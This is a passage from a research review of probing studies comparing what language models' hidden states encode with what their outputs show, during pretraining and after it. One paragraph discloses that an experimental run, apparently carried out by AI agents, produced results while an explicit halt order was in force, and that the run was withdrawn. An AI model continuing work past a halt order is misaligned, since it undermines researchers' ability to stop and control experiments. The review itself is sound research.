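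The symbol probe did best at a position before the one from which the network answers. It scored 6.2% (p = 0.004) at the answering position. This would fit a network that has begun to work out the answer but doesn't yet carry it to where the readout needs it, as in the experiments by Agarwal and by Biran and colleagues. But the two scores alone aren't enough to establish this, because a linear probe can also read information more easily at one position than another.

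The pooled percentages also hide large differences between answers. In both wordings, about half of the 40 answers contributed nothing, including those with the fewest questions. Lam-Muir did not plan a statistical comparison between the wordings, so the higher score for symbols is not evidence that symbols make answers more accessible.

Lam-Muir also did not test the probes on answers or starting entities that were absent from the probes' training data. A probe can score higher by recognising entities from its training data, as Hewitt and Liang's control task showed for words. Comparison with the untrained network partly controls for this, because that network's hidden states also reveal which entity and relations the question contains. That may be why the probe on the untrained symbolic network scored above 2.5%.

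Most importantly, the experiment does not show that the network used the information the probes found. Lam-Muir describes this information only as accessible and says intervention is the necessary next step. The effects are small, they come from one synthetic world and one type of network, and no other group has repeated the measurements.

### The curve that Lam-Muir declined to draw

These probes allow a comparison between an untrained network and one still learning to answer correctly. Lam-Muir also planned to track the probe's accuracy through the whole stage, which might have shown whether the information built up gradually or appeared all at once.

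The probe was meant for questions that the network could not yet answer, so each question left the pool once the network learned to answer it. This was an obstacle because a rise or fall in the curve could then reflect a change in the pool rather than in the hidden states.

A fixed set of questions would have avoided this. Lam-Muir required at least two questions for each of the 40 answers, all eligible at every checkpoint in some unbroken stretch of training. No stretch met this requirement. The largest fixed set had 84 questions, more than the minimum of 80, but they covered too few of the answers. No question was eligible throughout the stage.

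Lam-Muir had ruled out five ways around the problem in advance:

- smoothing the curve
- shortening the stretch of training
- moving the points before arrival at which the probe would read the hidden states
- relaxing the requirement of two questions per answer
- inventing a new definition of when accessibility begins

The verdict was "not cleanly evaluable", and Lam-Muir never collected the hidden states for the curve. The study therefore does not establish whether accessibility grew steadily, jumped or stayed flat.

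The decision was right, given that the test's rules were already fixed. But the failure was partly due to the amount of data. Lam-Muir chose the threshold of two questions for each of 40 answers, and a much larger supply of held-out questions might have met it over short stretches. More questions would not have helped with the full stage, which ends only when the network answers more than 95% of the held-out questions.

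The 5.6% sentence result and its published p-value come from a second attempt at the experiment. The first run produced a complete set of figures, including a p-value, while an explicit order to halt was in force. Lam-Muir had relied on a check of which process was running, but that check could not confirm what it was supposed to. Lam-Muir permanently withdrew the run and repeated the experiment on an independent set of questions. The study deserves credit for disclosing this. Another early analysis gave no result because there were too few held-out questions for the planned statistic, although a test with a known effect confirmed that the procedure could detect one.

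### An answer that appears within one pass

The companion paper covers a much shorter timescale: the successive passes through the block as a trained network processes one question. Lam-Muir trained a symbolic network with Kohli and colleagues' recipe until it reached questions of 21 steps. After every pass, the readout converted the hidden state into logits, as if the network had to answer at that point. The margin here is the logit of the correct answer minus the highest logit of any other answer.

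On 340 questions, longer chains needed more passes. The correct answer typically ranked first after one pass for questions with one or two steps, two passes for three to five steps, three for six to eight, and four for nine or ten.

The correct answer's margin over its strongest rival rose abruptly. For six-step questions, the median margin was −2.7 logits just before the decisive pass and +7.0 just after it. Relative to that rival, the odds went from about 15 to 1 against the correct answer to about 1,000 to 1 in its favour. The evidence for an abrupt change is its size, because the change of sign follows from Lam-Muir's definition of the decisive pass as the one in which the correct answer first came top. Among passes that began with a similar margin but did not produce the answer, 90% changed the margin by less than 3.15 logits, whereas 96% of decisive passes changed it by more than that.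 This comparison rests on only 71 such passes, all from questions with six or more steps.

The intermediate entities, by contrast, never met Lam-Muir's criterion for appearing in the readout. Someone who watched only the readout would never have seen any sign of Ruth, but would eventually have seen it give Harlow with near certainty.

Lam-Muir concludes that the sudden decision happens at the readout, where a hidden calculation becomes a definite answer. But the same figures also fit a more ordinary explanation, that the decisive pass may be the one in which the network reaches the end of the chain. Before that pass, the readout would have no finished answer to show. The measurements come only after all four layers have run, and Massoli and colleagues found that each extra pass typically lets such networks handle two or three more steps of a chain. Measuring the margin after each of the four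 layers would show whether the rise is still abrupt at a finer scale.

After the answer appears, the hidden state still changes a lot without affecting the answer. About 96% of the movement (in squared length) changes only the vector's length, not its direction. The network rescales the vector before the readout, so this part of the movement typically changed the logits by less than 0.00001.

An earlier analysis by Lam-Muir had found that the hidden state moved unusually slowly at the decisive pass, as though the calculation were settling. Lam-Muir withdrew that interpretation after control measurements showed that the slowdown tracked the length of the vector. A related claim, that the vector turns sharply at that pass, met the planned threshold of 1.5 in the raw hidden states (1.62) but not after the rescaling (1.46), so the paper reports the claim about the rescaled states as unconfirmed.

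The companion paper has one result about training time. When the network first became competent, its hidden state did not yet settle firmly after the decisive pass. This stable form of the answer developed during later training. The internal changes therefore continued after the network could answer, and they may have begun before it could.

These results all come from one small network and a comparison with the network Kohli and colleagues released, which used the same random seed. The two networks matched in the timing of their answers but differed in how far their hidden states moved from pass to pass. Nobody has tested other seeds. AI agents built the network and ran the experiments under Lam-Muir's direction, and an AI model helped design the analysis and draft the paper.

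### Intermediate entities that the finished network uses

Intermediate entities can be present in a network's hidden states even when its readout does not show them. Massoli and colleagues trained probes on the hidden states at each word of the question in Kohli and colleagues' finished networks. The probes recovered the intermediate entities in the order of the chain. At the answering position, the networks' own readout seldom ranked these entities first. The exception was the entity just before the answer, which ranked first in 6–42% of six-step questions after the second pass in networks trained with a varying number of passes. This is hard to reconcile with Lam-Muir's finding that no intermediates appeared at all, unless the two papers' criteria explain the difference.

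To check whether the network used these entities, Massoli and colleagues paired ten-step questions that had different starting points but the same remaining relations. They then replaced part of one hidden state with the corresponding part from the other question:

h′ = h + P(h_donor − h)

Here h is the original hidden state and h_donor is the one from the other question. The hidden state has 768 dimensions, and P keeps only the part of the difference that lies along the 199 directions the probe uses to distinguish entities. In the shorter example about Ann, this would replace Ruth with Vera and leave the rest of the hidden state unchanged.

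When they did this before any of the second to fifth passes, the network gave the answer that followed from the inserted entity in 79–97% of cases. Changes of equal size in random directions produced that answer in only 10–21%. When the other question had reached the same entity by a different route, the network kept its original answer more than 99.5% of the time. This is good evidence that the network uses the identity of the intermediate entity to find the next one. On a related task, *Inside the Loop* (2026) also used patching to show that networks with a reused block depend on the intermediate steps that probes find in them.

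These experiments neither support nor weaken Lam-Muir's central result, because they concern intermediate entities in networks that had finished training and answered well, whereas Lam-Muir's probes looked for the final answer in networks that were still getting it wrong. Making the same replacements at checkpoints before the networks could answer correctly would show whether the faint early information influenced the logits. Jin, Yang and Wang (2026), in *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, have already repeated interventions throughout the training of other models. In a symbolic task similar to Lam-Muir's, *How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025) found that swapping intermediate states had almost no effect until the model began to learn to combine facts. If Lam-Muir's networks behaved the same way, a probe could have detected something about the answer before the network had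 a working chain to produce it.

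## Language models followed through pretraining

Researchers who study how language models develop usually have to work with checkpoints that someone else saved during pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Many use Pythia, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI. Each Pythia model has 154 checkpoints, from step 0, before any training, to step 143,000. The early checkpoints are close together, but none were saved between steps 512 and 1,000, and from step 1,000 onward they are 1,000 steps apart.

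### Two earlier studies

In *Probing Across Time*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021) ran a large set of tests on checkpoints of RoBERTa, a language model that fills in missing words. The model learned grammar quickly, and that knowledge stayed stable. It learned facts and common sense more slowly, and how well it learned them depended more on the kind of text it had read. Most reasoning abilities never became stable. However, the tests measured different things. Some trained a classifier on the model's hidden states, while others, including those for facts, scored the words the model predicted. Facts that seem to have been learned later than grammar may therefore only have been harder for the model to express.

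In *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2024), Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues tracked one internal structure while they trained BERT. Some of BERT's attention components specialise in a single grammatical relation, such as the one between a verb and its object. This specialisation formed abruptly during training, and scores on grammar tests rose afterwards. When the researchers added a penalty that kept the specialisation from forming, the model did not develop its usual grammatical ability, which is much stronger evidence of a connection than the order of events. However, briefly suppressing the specialisation produced a better model than ordinary training did. The specialisation apparently competes with other useful things the model could be learning, so forming it as early as possible is not ideal.

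### Two moving parts behind one logit

When a model's answers improve during pretraining, the cause may lie in its hidden states, in its readout, or in both, since training changes both. *Learning to Read Out*, by Matteo He and colleagues, is the most detailed attempt to separate them. If h is the last hidden state at an early checkpoint, w is the readout's row for a token, and Δ marks the change by a later checkpoint, then the token's logit changes by

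Δℓ = Δh · w + h · Δw + Δh · Δw

The first term is what the new hidden state would contribute with the old readout, and the second is what the new readout would contribute with the old hidden state. The third term appears only when both change.

The same equation holds for a margin, with the difference between two rows in place of w. Suppose the hidden state is a single number that grows from 1 to 3, while the difference between the rows for "are" and "is" goes from −0.2 to 0.5. The margin rises from −0.2 to 1.5, so the answer switches from "is" to "are". The three terms are −0.4 from the change in the hidden state, 0.7 from the change in the rows, and 1.4 from the two changes together. The change in the hidden state would have made the answer worse on its own, and most of the improvement depended on both changes, which no one could tell from the logits alone.

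Replacing a model's readout while keeping its hidden state fixed isolates the readout's effect on the output. The prompt "The keys to the cabinet" should continue with "are", although the nearest noun is singular. At training step 1,000, Pythia-1B preferred "is". With the same hidden state and the readout from the end of training, it preferred "are". On 320 prompts of this kind, the swap raised accuracy from 80.0% to 92.5%.

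A control casts doubt on the idea that this gain came from a better arrangement of the readout's rows. Training can rotate all 50,000 rows together without changing how they lie relative to one another. The researchers therefore rotated the final readout to match the early one as closely as possible and repeated the swap. If a better arrangement had produced the gain, the gain should have survived the rotation, but accuracy fell to 56.6%, well below that of the model's own readout. The swap shows that the same hidden state can lead to either answer depending on the readout, but it does not show that later training had arranged the rows for "is" and "are" better.

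### Subject number at step 512

A probe avoids this difficulty because it does not use any checkpoint's readout. The researchers trained probes to tell whether the subject of a sentence was singular or plural, and tested them on nouns they had not been trained on. They compared the probes with the model's choice between singular and plural verb forms.

| Model and example prompt | Probe before training | Probe at step 512 | Answers at step 512 | Answers at step 2,000 |
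|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B, "The keys to the cabinet" | 60% | 93% | 50% | 100% |
| Pythia-6.9B, "The judge by the street" | 43% | 95% | 49% | 90% |
| Pythia-1B, "The author that admires the senators" | 56% | 100% | 22% | 55% |
| Pythia-6.9B, "Katherine can't help" (herself or himself) | 60% | 63% | 48% | 90% |

In the first three rows, the probe was close to its ceiling while the model's answers were at chance or worse. A probe given only the words of the "keys" prompts stayed near chance, as expected, because the test nouns were new to it. The hidden states must therefore have encoded number in a way that different nouns shared. No readout from another intermediate checkpoint did better than the model's own on the "keys" prompts, so a slightly older readout would not have improved the answers.

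The accuracy of 50% could come from a misplaced threshold or a misaligned readout. With a misplaced threshold, the model might always prefer the more common word "is", which would score exactly 50% because half of the subjects are singular. The AUC of the margins would distinguish the two explanations. A fixed preference cannot explain the 22% in the third row, because it would score 50% on balanced labels. There, the model's answers carried information about the subject's number, but they were usually the opposite of the correct ones.

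The lag was also short for the simpler sentences. By step 1,000, the next public checkpoint, the answers had already improved in the first two rows, so the probe's lead is visible at only one checkpoint. The 488 steps between the two checkpoints are about 0.3% of training. For "herself" and "himself", the probe and the answers improved together. The gap lasted longer for the sentences about the author and the senators. At the end of training, Pythia-1B chose the right verb 79% of the time, while the probe's accuracy was still 100%.

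Some of the other gaps have little to do with learning. In one task, the prompt was "Lisa and Jane went to the store. Jane waited. Lisa gave the ring to", and a probe had to identify whether the recipient was the first or the second name. This probe, mentioned earlier, scored 92.8% before training because even random layers preserve some information about word positions, which was nearly enough for the task. Probes for questions such as "Which is greater, 64 or 84?" also started high, at 86–89%. Individual numbers appeared in both the training and the test data, so the probe could have learned each number's size from its labels. The final gap on this question, 100% for the probe and 63% for Pythia-6.9B, is therefore weak evidence that the model had compared the numbers.

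### When the readout changes most

To track how the readout changed, the researchers described every token's row at 32 checkpoints as a sum of a few directions from a shared dictionary. Each direction could grow, shrink or turn during training. They looked for a period when six measures of change were high at the same time. In three Pythia models, this period ran from step 512 to about step 1,600, or 0.4–1.1% of the way through training. They fitted 21 dictionaries with different settings, and 20 gave the same period. In OLMo-2-7B, a model from another family, the strongest candidate lay 1–3% of the way through the first stage of training, but it was not clearly distinguishable from chance (p = 0.12).

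In a separate test that did not use the dictionary, the researchers trained probes on the rows of Pythia-160M's readout to recognise 35 broad categories of words, such as nouns for animals. Median accuracy rose from 50% at the start of pretraining to 87% at the end, and 33 categories had their largest gain between steps 128 and 1,000. The probe's success on nouns that name relations was an artefact of the data split, as accuracy fell to 50% when the researchers kept variants such as "dog" and "Dog" on the same side. The early rise in the other categories remained.

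The window overlaps the period when Pythia's answers about subjects and verbs improved. A late-developing readout is therefore a plausible cause, but hidden states were also changing quickly then.

Readout swaps on ordinary text give more direct evidence of a lag, although its size depends heavily on the language. On Wikipedia articles in nine languages, replacing Pythia-1B's step-256 readout with the one from step 1,000, while keeping the hidden states from step 256, made the probability of the correct next token about 4.5 times higher on a geometric average. This average mostly reflects languages that the model had rarely seen, because English supplied only 2.3% of the predictions but about 97% of Pythia's training text. For English alone, the best later readout raised the probability by only about 5%, and the one from step 1,000 roughly halved it.

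### Training the readout faster or slower

None of these comparisons changes how the model learns, so the researchers trained three small models, each with 31 million parameters, from the same starting point on the same data. They varied only the readout's learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the readout's weights. One model used the normal rate, one used a quarter of that rate, and one used four times that rate.

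The faster the readout learned, the earlier its structure developed and the smaller the early gap between a probe and the model's answers. The gap had closed by step 1,024 at the normal and fast rates, and by step 2,048 at the slow rate. After 0.27 billion training tokens, the fast model gave the correct next token about 3.3 times the probability that the normal model did, on a geometric average. By the end of the experiment, all the models had almost equal losses. An early comparison would therefore have made the fast rate look much better, when it had mainly developed the readout sooner.

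This is the strongest evidence that the readout's own learning speed can delay correct answers, but the test was narrow. The probe predicted which of four frequency classes the next token belonged to, not a grammatical or logical property. The researchers ran each setting once. The readout contains about 42% of the parameters in these models, compared with about 10% in Pythia-1B, so its learning rate may matter less in larger models. Changing the rate also changes the hidden states, because the readout affects every update to the layers before it, so the experiment does not isolate the readout's share of the delay.

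### When the model may not understand the question

The gap between a model's internal representations and its behaviour can last much longer when a test requires the model to understand an unusual question than when it tests subject-verb agreement, which is part of predicting ordinary text. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) studied whether models can report a change made to their hidden states. They gave OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences, added a vector to the hidden states of every word in one of them, and asked which sentence had been altered. The vector was four times as long as a typical hidden state at that layer.

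After 8.4 billion training tokens, a probe identified the altered sentence 98.3% of the time, but the model was right only 11.1% of the time, the same as guessing. In the released base model, after several trillion more tokens, the probe scored 99.1% and the model 89.6%. Since the researchers altered each of the nine sentences equally often, a model that always named the same sentence would also score 11.1%. The early model may not have learned what "altered" referred to, in which case the gap is evidence that it had not learned the task, rather than that the readout failed to carry the answer to the output.

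The probe was also right 37.2% of the time before any training, so part of its accuracy came from information that even an untrained network passes on. The results also depend on the layer and strength used to add the vector, which Rubin and colleagues chose after seeing which settings gave the released model its best answers. When they added the vector at layer 6 instead of layer 0, the same model was right only 37.7% of the time, while a probe scored 83.1%. Someone who tested only at layer 6 would have concluded that the ability was still largely missing at the end of pretraining.

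### Names and tasks: a gap that grows

In the grammar tests, the accuracy of the answers mostly caught up with the probe's. Ravulapalli and Chadha found the opposite trend in a test of recall from the prompt. Each prompt listed several names with a one-word task for each, added some distracting words, and then asked for one name's task. With six names, a random choice among the listed tasks would be correct 16.7% of the time.

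One version of the experiment covered every public checkpoint of Pythia-1.4B. The probe's accuracy rose from 26.1% to 97.2%, while the model's own accuracy reached only 61.0%. At the final checkpoint, the probe found the right task in 95.3% of the cases the model got wrong. The probe never became reliable in Pythia-410M, so the effect depends on model size.

The probe's accuracy improved faster than the model's and ended higher, but these results do not show that the information became accessible before the model started to use it in its answers. In a test they had announced in advance, Ravulapalli and Chadha estimated that the model's accuracy started to rise after 1.15 times as many training steps as the probe's. The interval was 0.79 to 1.63, which includes 1, or no delay. The probe was also already above the random baseline at the first checkpoint, so it is unclear when it started to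 improve.

It is also unclear where the information gets lost. Ravulapalli and Chadha found no advantage for a decoder trained on the last hidden state over one trained on the logits. On the late model's errors, the hidden-state decoder was right 14.0% of the time and the logit decoder 18.1%. Both are close to what guessing among the six listed tasks would give, so the decoders may have learned little beyond which tasks were in the prompt. Comparing two such weak decoders therefore gives almost no evidence about whether the readout lost information. The successful probe had read a layer chosen on separate data, and in a related experiment, probing the best layer was about 32 percentage points more accurate than probing the last one late in training. Some of the information may therefore be lost in the layers before the readout.

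The same study shows why researchers need to train a new probe for every checkpoint. During later training of an OLMo 3 model on coding tasks, the score of a probe fitted at the start fell from 86.4% to 71.4%. The score of probes refitted at each checkpoint fell only to 79.2%, so about half of the apparent loss of information came from using an outdated probe.

### Steering early and late in training

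Ravulapalli and Chadha also tried to correct the errors by steering, which meant adding a vector to a hidden state. In two conditions, the vector pointed away from the task the model had named and towards either the right task or the task the probe had identified. In a third, its direction was random. The vector was always half as long as the hidden state.

| Checkpoint | Errors corrected with the right target | With the probe's target | With a random direction |
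|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B, step 1,000 | 3% | 1% | 2% |
| Pythia-1.4B, step 8,000 | 80% | 19% | 4% |
| Pythia-1.4B, step 143,000 | 89% | 64% | 8% |
| Pythia-6.9B, step 1,000 | 13% | 8% | 2% |
| Pythia-6.9B, step 8,000 | 46% | 16% | 3% |
| Pythia-6.9B, step 143,000 | 87% | 55% | 8% |

Steering towards the right task supplies the answer, so it can succeed even if the network had no such signal of its own. Success shows only that the rest of the network can respond to the signal. In Pythia-1.4B, this response was nearly complete by step 8,000. Steering towards the target chosen by the probe improved much later, either because the probe chose better targets or because the network began to respond differently.

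Another set of trials from the same study favours the first explanation for this model. In these trials, the probe identified the right task in 23% of the model's errors at steps 1,000 and 8,000, and in 83% at the end. If steering worked equally well whenever the probe was right, it should correct about 0.23 × 80% = 18% of errors at step 8,000, close to the observed 19%. For the final checkpoint, the same calculation gives 74%, somewhat more than the observed 64%. The comparison is rough because the two sets contain different trials, and Ravulapalli and Chadha leave the cause open. But it suggests that, unexpectedly, the network could act on a correct signal before a probe could reliably find one in its hidden states.

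Corrected errors are also an incomplete measure of steering's effect, because steering can make correct answers wrong. Over all trials, steering by the probe's target lowered Pythia-1.4B's accuracy from 25.5% to 23.8% at step 8,000, but raised it from 32.3% to 75.3% at the end of training.

Steering became effective much later for emotions. *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* (She, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared hidden states from scenes with different emotions to find a direction for each emotion, then added that direction to the model's upper layers. In CrystalCoder, an open model, steering towards anger had no notable effect until about 68% of the way through training, when the effect rose sharply. The model could express anger in response to a prompt well before then. Fear became steerable at about the same stage as anger, while sadness, surprise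 and disgust came later and still gave inconclusive results at the end of training.

These dates partly depend on the method. She and colleagues extracted a new direction from each checkpoint, and the early directions were noisy. As with Pythia-1.4B at step 8,000, steering may have failed because the researchers could not yet find a good direction, rather than because a good one would have had no effect. They also fine-tuned each checkpoint on conversations before the test, so the models they tested differed from the original pretrained checkpoints. The scores also depended on the final model, because ChatGPT rated the results against that model's steered output.

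### Facts first, a sense of truth later

A probe can also start to succeed only after a model answers correctly, if it tests for something that those answers don't require. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) studied how networks come to represent whether a statement is true. They trained a small transformer on pairs of statements, each linking a subject to an attribute. In 99% of the pairs both attributes were correct, and in the rest both were random. A network that detects that the first statement is false can therefore avoid a confident mistake on the second.

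Within 1,000 batches, the network had memorised the facts and named the right attribute in more than 99% of the true pairs. A probe could separate true from false pairs only after about 7,500 batches. The truth signal began to affect the network's answers at roughly the same time, when the network started to give the memorised attribute a lower probability after a false statement.

The delay makes sense because the signal helps so little. With very many possible attributes, knowing whether a pair is true saves at most 1 bit per prediction. It saves that much when half the pairs are true, but only about 0.08 bits when 99% of them are. The signal took longer to appear when false pairs were rarer, and it never appeared in this network when there were no false pairs.

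The network had to learn the facts first because it detects a false statement by comparing the stated attribute with the one it learned. In the one-layer version, the vectors for a subject and its correct attribute roughly cancel out, so true statements lie near the centre of the space and false ones lie further out. A linear probe fails at this point because no flat boundary can separate the centre from the region around it. The network then rescales every vector to the same length, which turns the difference in distance into a difference in direction that the probe can detect.

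Ravfogel and colleagues then looked for the same sequence in Pythia-6.9B. They had the model complete a factual statement that followed other statements, either all true or all false, and trained a probe to distinguish the two cases.

| Step | Facts completed correctly | AUC of the truth probe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.383 |
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.467 |
| 3,000 | 24.2% | 0.587 |
| 10,000 | 54.7% | 0.667 |
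| 40,000 | 72.7% | 0.759 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.831 |

The order is much less clear here. The probe began to improve while the model was still learning most of its facts, and both then continued to rise by similar amounts. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that this happens because a real model keeps being trained on new facts, whereas the small network could memorise all of its facts early. The AUC of 0.383 before training also casts doubt on the measurement. An untrained network has learned nothing about truth, so a score that far below 0.5 must come from noise or from the way the researchers arranged the data, and either could also distort the later scores.

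## Finished language models whose answers lag behind their hidden states

The claim that language models "know more than they show" comes mainly from studies that examine models at a single point after training. These studies can't show when information became accessible, but they can compare what a probe recovers from the hidden states with what could be recovered from the outputs. How well the claim is supported depends largely on how thoroughly researchers search the outputs.

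### Detecting errors from the answer's own tokens

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, had four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters give free-form answers to questions, then trained linear probes to predict whether each answer was correct. They probed the tokens of the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a long sentence about the capital of Connecticut, whereas earlier studies had mostly probed the last token of the question or of the reply. For Mistral-7B-Instruct on trivia questions, probing the answer tokens gave an AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.71 at the end of the reply.

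They also tried to detect errors from the outputs alone, using the model's confidence in the tokens it had written or in the truth of its own answer. The table gives the AUC of the best output-based method and of the probe.

| Task | Mistral 7B, outputs | Mistral 7B, probe | Llama 3 8B, outputs | Llama 3 8B, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Pronouns (a test of gender bias) | 0.59 | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.93 |
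| Mathematics | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.95 |

The probe did better every time, but its lead ranged from 0.04 to 0.33. A probe trained on one dataset and tested on another usually beat guessing but rarely beat the logits. Transfer worked best between tasks that need similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions, so the probes were not detecting a general signal of truth.

A probe that spots wrong answers may only be detecting that the model is unsure, which it could do even if the hidden states didn't contain the right answer. To look for information about the right answer itself, Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question and had the probe choose one. Accuracy rose by 30 to 40 percentage points in some groups of questions, including those where the model mostly repeated the same wrong answer but occasionally gave the right one. These groups had the most room for improvement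 because the model's usual answer was nearly always wrong. The probe added little on questions the model already answered correctly most of the time.

### Right answers that a model never gives

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, turned "hidden knowledge" into something measurable. They start with a question, some correct answers, some plausible wrong ones, and any method that uses the model to give each answer a score. Their measure K is the share of pairs that the scores put in the right order:

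K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs of one correct and one wrong answer)

A model has hidden knowledge if a score computed from its hidden states gives a clearly higher average K than any score computed from its output probabilities.

For example, one question for Gemma 2 9B was which company makes the Volvo B58, which is a bus, but BMW also makes an engine called the B58. Two of the candidate answers were correct ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four were wrong, which gives eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer.

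| How the answers get their scores | K |
|---|---|
| Probability of generating the answer | 3/8 |
| The same probability, adjusted for length | 2/8 |
| Probability of "True" when the model has to judge the answer | 5/8 |
| Linear probe on the hidden states | 8/8 |

The probe gave "Volvo" only an 8% chance of being correct, but it gave every wrong answer a lower chance. K, like AUC, depends only on how the answers are ranked.

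Gekhman and colleagues repeated this with three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and used another language model to judge which were correct. The probe had the highest average K for every model and every type of question. Its K was on average 40% higher than that of the best output-based score, which was always the probability of "True" (a K of 0.7 against 0.5 would be a 40% lead). The lead was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. Llama's gap was small because its probability of "True" was much better than its probability of generating the answer at separating correct answers from wrong ones, often picking out correct answers that Llama was unlikely to generate.

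For 56% of the questions, none of the 1,000 sampled answers was correct. The researchers added the correct answer to the candidates, and in 9% of all questions the probe then ranked it above every wrong one. This is less likely to happen by chance when there are more wrong candidates. A random ordering would put the correct answer first one time in five with four wrong candidates, as in the Volvo example, and about one time in a hundred with a hundred.

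Using the probe to choose among the model's own 1,000 samples raised accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%, although the samples included a correct answer for 44.3% of the questions. This method therefore selected a wrong answer for nearly half of the questions where a correct one was available.

The comparison also favours the probe because the probe was trained on about 2,000 labelled questions of the same four types, whereas the output-based scores had no training. Under Gekhman and colleagues' definition, the probe has to beat every possible output-based score, but they tested three. A classifier trained on those three scores with the same labels would have been harder to beat.

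Researchers can also look for blocked answers without a probe. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) wrote the first token of the correct answer into the model's reply and let the model continue. (Their paper and Ruscio and Thompson's share the main title *On the Tip of the Tongue*.) On English questions with answers of at least two tokens, this corrected 40–50% of the errors in 13 of 16 open models, including the two largest, which have 70 and 72 billion parameters. A random first token lowered accuracy.

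The first token reveals part of the answer, so a corrected error does not prove that the model had stored the fact. However, the method worked about two-thirds of the time when the correct first token was the model's second to fifth choice, and less than a third of the time when it ranked below the top thousand. The models could also solve most of the corrected questions without any hint if they reasoned before answering. For these questions, at least, the models probably had the information and started with the wrong word.

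### The model that always answered YES

Open questions allow so many possible answers that researchers can't easily tell how much information the output scores contain. Villuri and colleagues avoided this problem by restricting the answer to YES or NO. They used Zhou and colleagues' collection of 600 arguments, in which each of 30 logical structures appears in 20 subject areas. For each argument, they paired the true conclusion with a false one that differed by a single change in meaning. Most of these changes were negations. Others swapped two parts of the sentence, so the true and false conclusions contained the same words.

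Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, answered YES to all 1,200 conclusions. It also answered YES to 503 further false conclusions that the researchers generated using fixed rules. The probe on its hidden states had an AUC of 0.96 and classified 89.8% of the conclusions correctly.

Part of the probe's success did not depend on logic. When the researchers removed the premises from the prompt, a probe could still tell true conclusions from false ones with an AUC of 0.82, presumably because many false conclusions sound odd by themselves. For negations alone, the AUC was 0.93. But when the false conclusion only swapped who did what, the AUC was 0.59 without the premises and 0.92 with them. For these items, the hidden states must have contained information about how the conclusion related to the premises, though there were only a few dozen such items.

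The researchers then looked at the margin, which needs no training. Its AUC was 0.89, so most of the information had already reached the model's logits. But all 1,200 margins were positive, and the best threshold was 2.93 instead of zero. At a margin of 2.93, the model gives YES about 19 times the probability of NO, so it would answer YES even to an item that its scores place on the border between valid and invalid.

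Moving the threshold raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. As with the probes, Villuri and colleagues tested the threshold only on logical structures they had not used to choose it. The result was about as good as any threshold could achieve, because the average margins for valid and invalid conclusions were 1.72 standard deviations apart, and the best threshold for two normal distributions that far apart gets 80.5% right. Placing the threshold at the median margin, which needs no labels, worked just as well. Another label-free method, which estimates the model's bias by replacing the content with meaningless placeholders, reached only 55.9%, so the bias depended on the content of the prompt.

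### What four worked examples changed

A user who can't see the logits can get nearly the same improvement by putting four worked examples in the prompt. The model then answered 81.9% of the questions correctly. The examples could have helped it reason better, or simply made it readier to answer NO. The margins point mainly to the second explanation:

| | Without examples | With four examples |
|---|---|---|
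| Threshold offset, in standard deviations | 4.64 | 0.01 |
| AUC of the margin | 0.880 | 0.893 |
| Accuracy of the answers | 50.0% | 81.9% |

The examples moved the margins to the right place but barely improved how well the margins separated valid from invalid conclusions. The examples also changed the order of some items, since the correlation between the two rankings was 0.79. When the model could write out its reasoning first, accuracy rose to 90.2%. No threshold on the original margins could have reached that accuracy, so writing out the reasoning must have done more than move the threshold.

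Villuri and colleagues also varied the phrasing of the question, the order of the options and the words for the two answers. Across 90 combinations in five models, accuracy fell steadily as the threshold offset grew, with a rank correlation of −0.93. Beyond an offset of about two standard deviations, all the models were at chance, however well their margins ranked the items. The AUC of the margin varied much less between prompts than accuracy did. When two phrasings produce very different scores, the difference therefore comes mostly from how readily the model answers YES, though someone who saw only the scores might conclude that it reasons unreliably.

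The repair was also sensitive to wording. A threshold chosen for one phrasing gave 77–83% accuracy on phrasings with a similar offset, but only 63–75% on phrasings whose offsets differed by two standard deviations.

The bias does not seem to come from training a model to please its users. Before that training, the 0.6-billion-parameter model already answered YES almost every time, with an offset of 2.6 standard deviations. The 4-billion-parameter model at the same stage had almost no offset and was right 91.4% of the time.

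### Errors that a better threshold leaves in place

In the larger models, the threshold was no longer the main problem. The 4-billion-parameter model answered 93.2% of the logic questions correctly, but the 8-billion-parameter model only 84.8%. Most of this difference came from 113 replies that contained neither YES nor NO. Scored only on its logits for those two words, the 8-billion-parameter model was right 94.3% of the time, and fitting a threshold did not improve this (94.2%).

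The probes could improve only slightly on the models' own answers. For the 4-billion-parameter model, a probe gave the right verdict on 63.4% of the 82 questions the model got wrong, or about 52 of them. The probe's overall accuracy was 95.0%, which implies that it got about 30 questions wrong that the model had answered correctly, for a net gain of about 22 questions in 1,200.

Yan and colleagues found that much larger gaps remained after they corrected the thresholds. They used logic puzzles with three possible answers and scored each answer by the probability of its full string of tokens. With Qwen3.5-9B, "unknown" scored highest on 999 of 1,000 puzzles. They then tested their two-number correction and a probe on puzzles with unfamiliar vocabulary. The next table compares these results with those for Qwen3-0.6B. Its last column is the improvement from the correction divided by the probe's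 lead over the uncorrected scores.

| Model and task | Before correction | After correction | Probe | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, YES or NO | 50.0% | 81.0% | 89.8% | 78% |
| Qwen3.5-2B, three answers | 33.3% | 38.1% | 66.1% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, three answers | 33.3% | 57.0% | 77.4% | 54% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, three answers | 33.3% | 60.2% | 83.0% | 54% |

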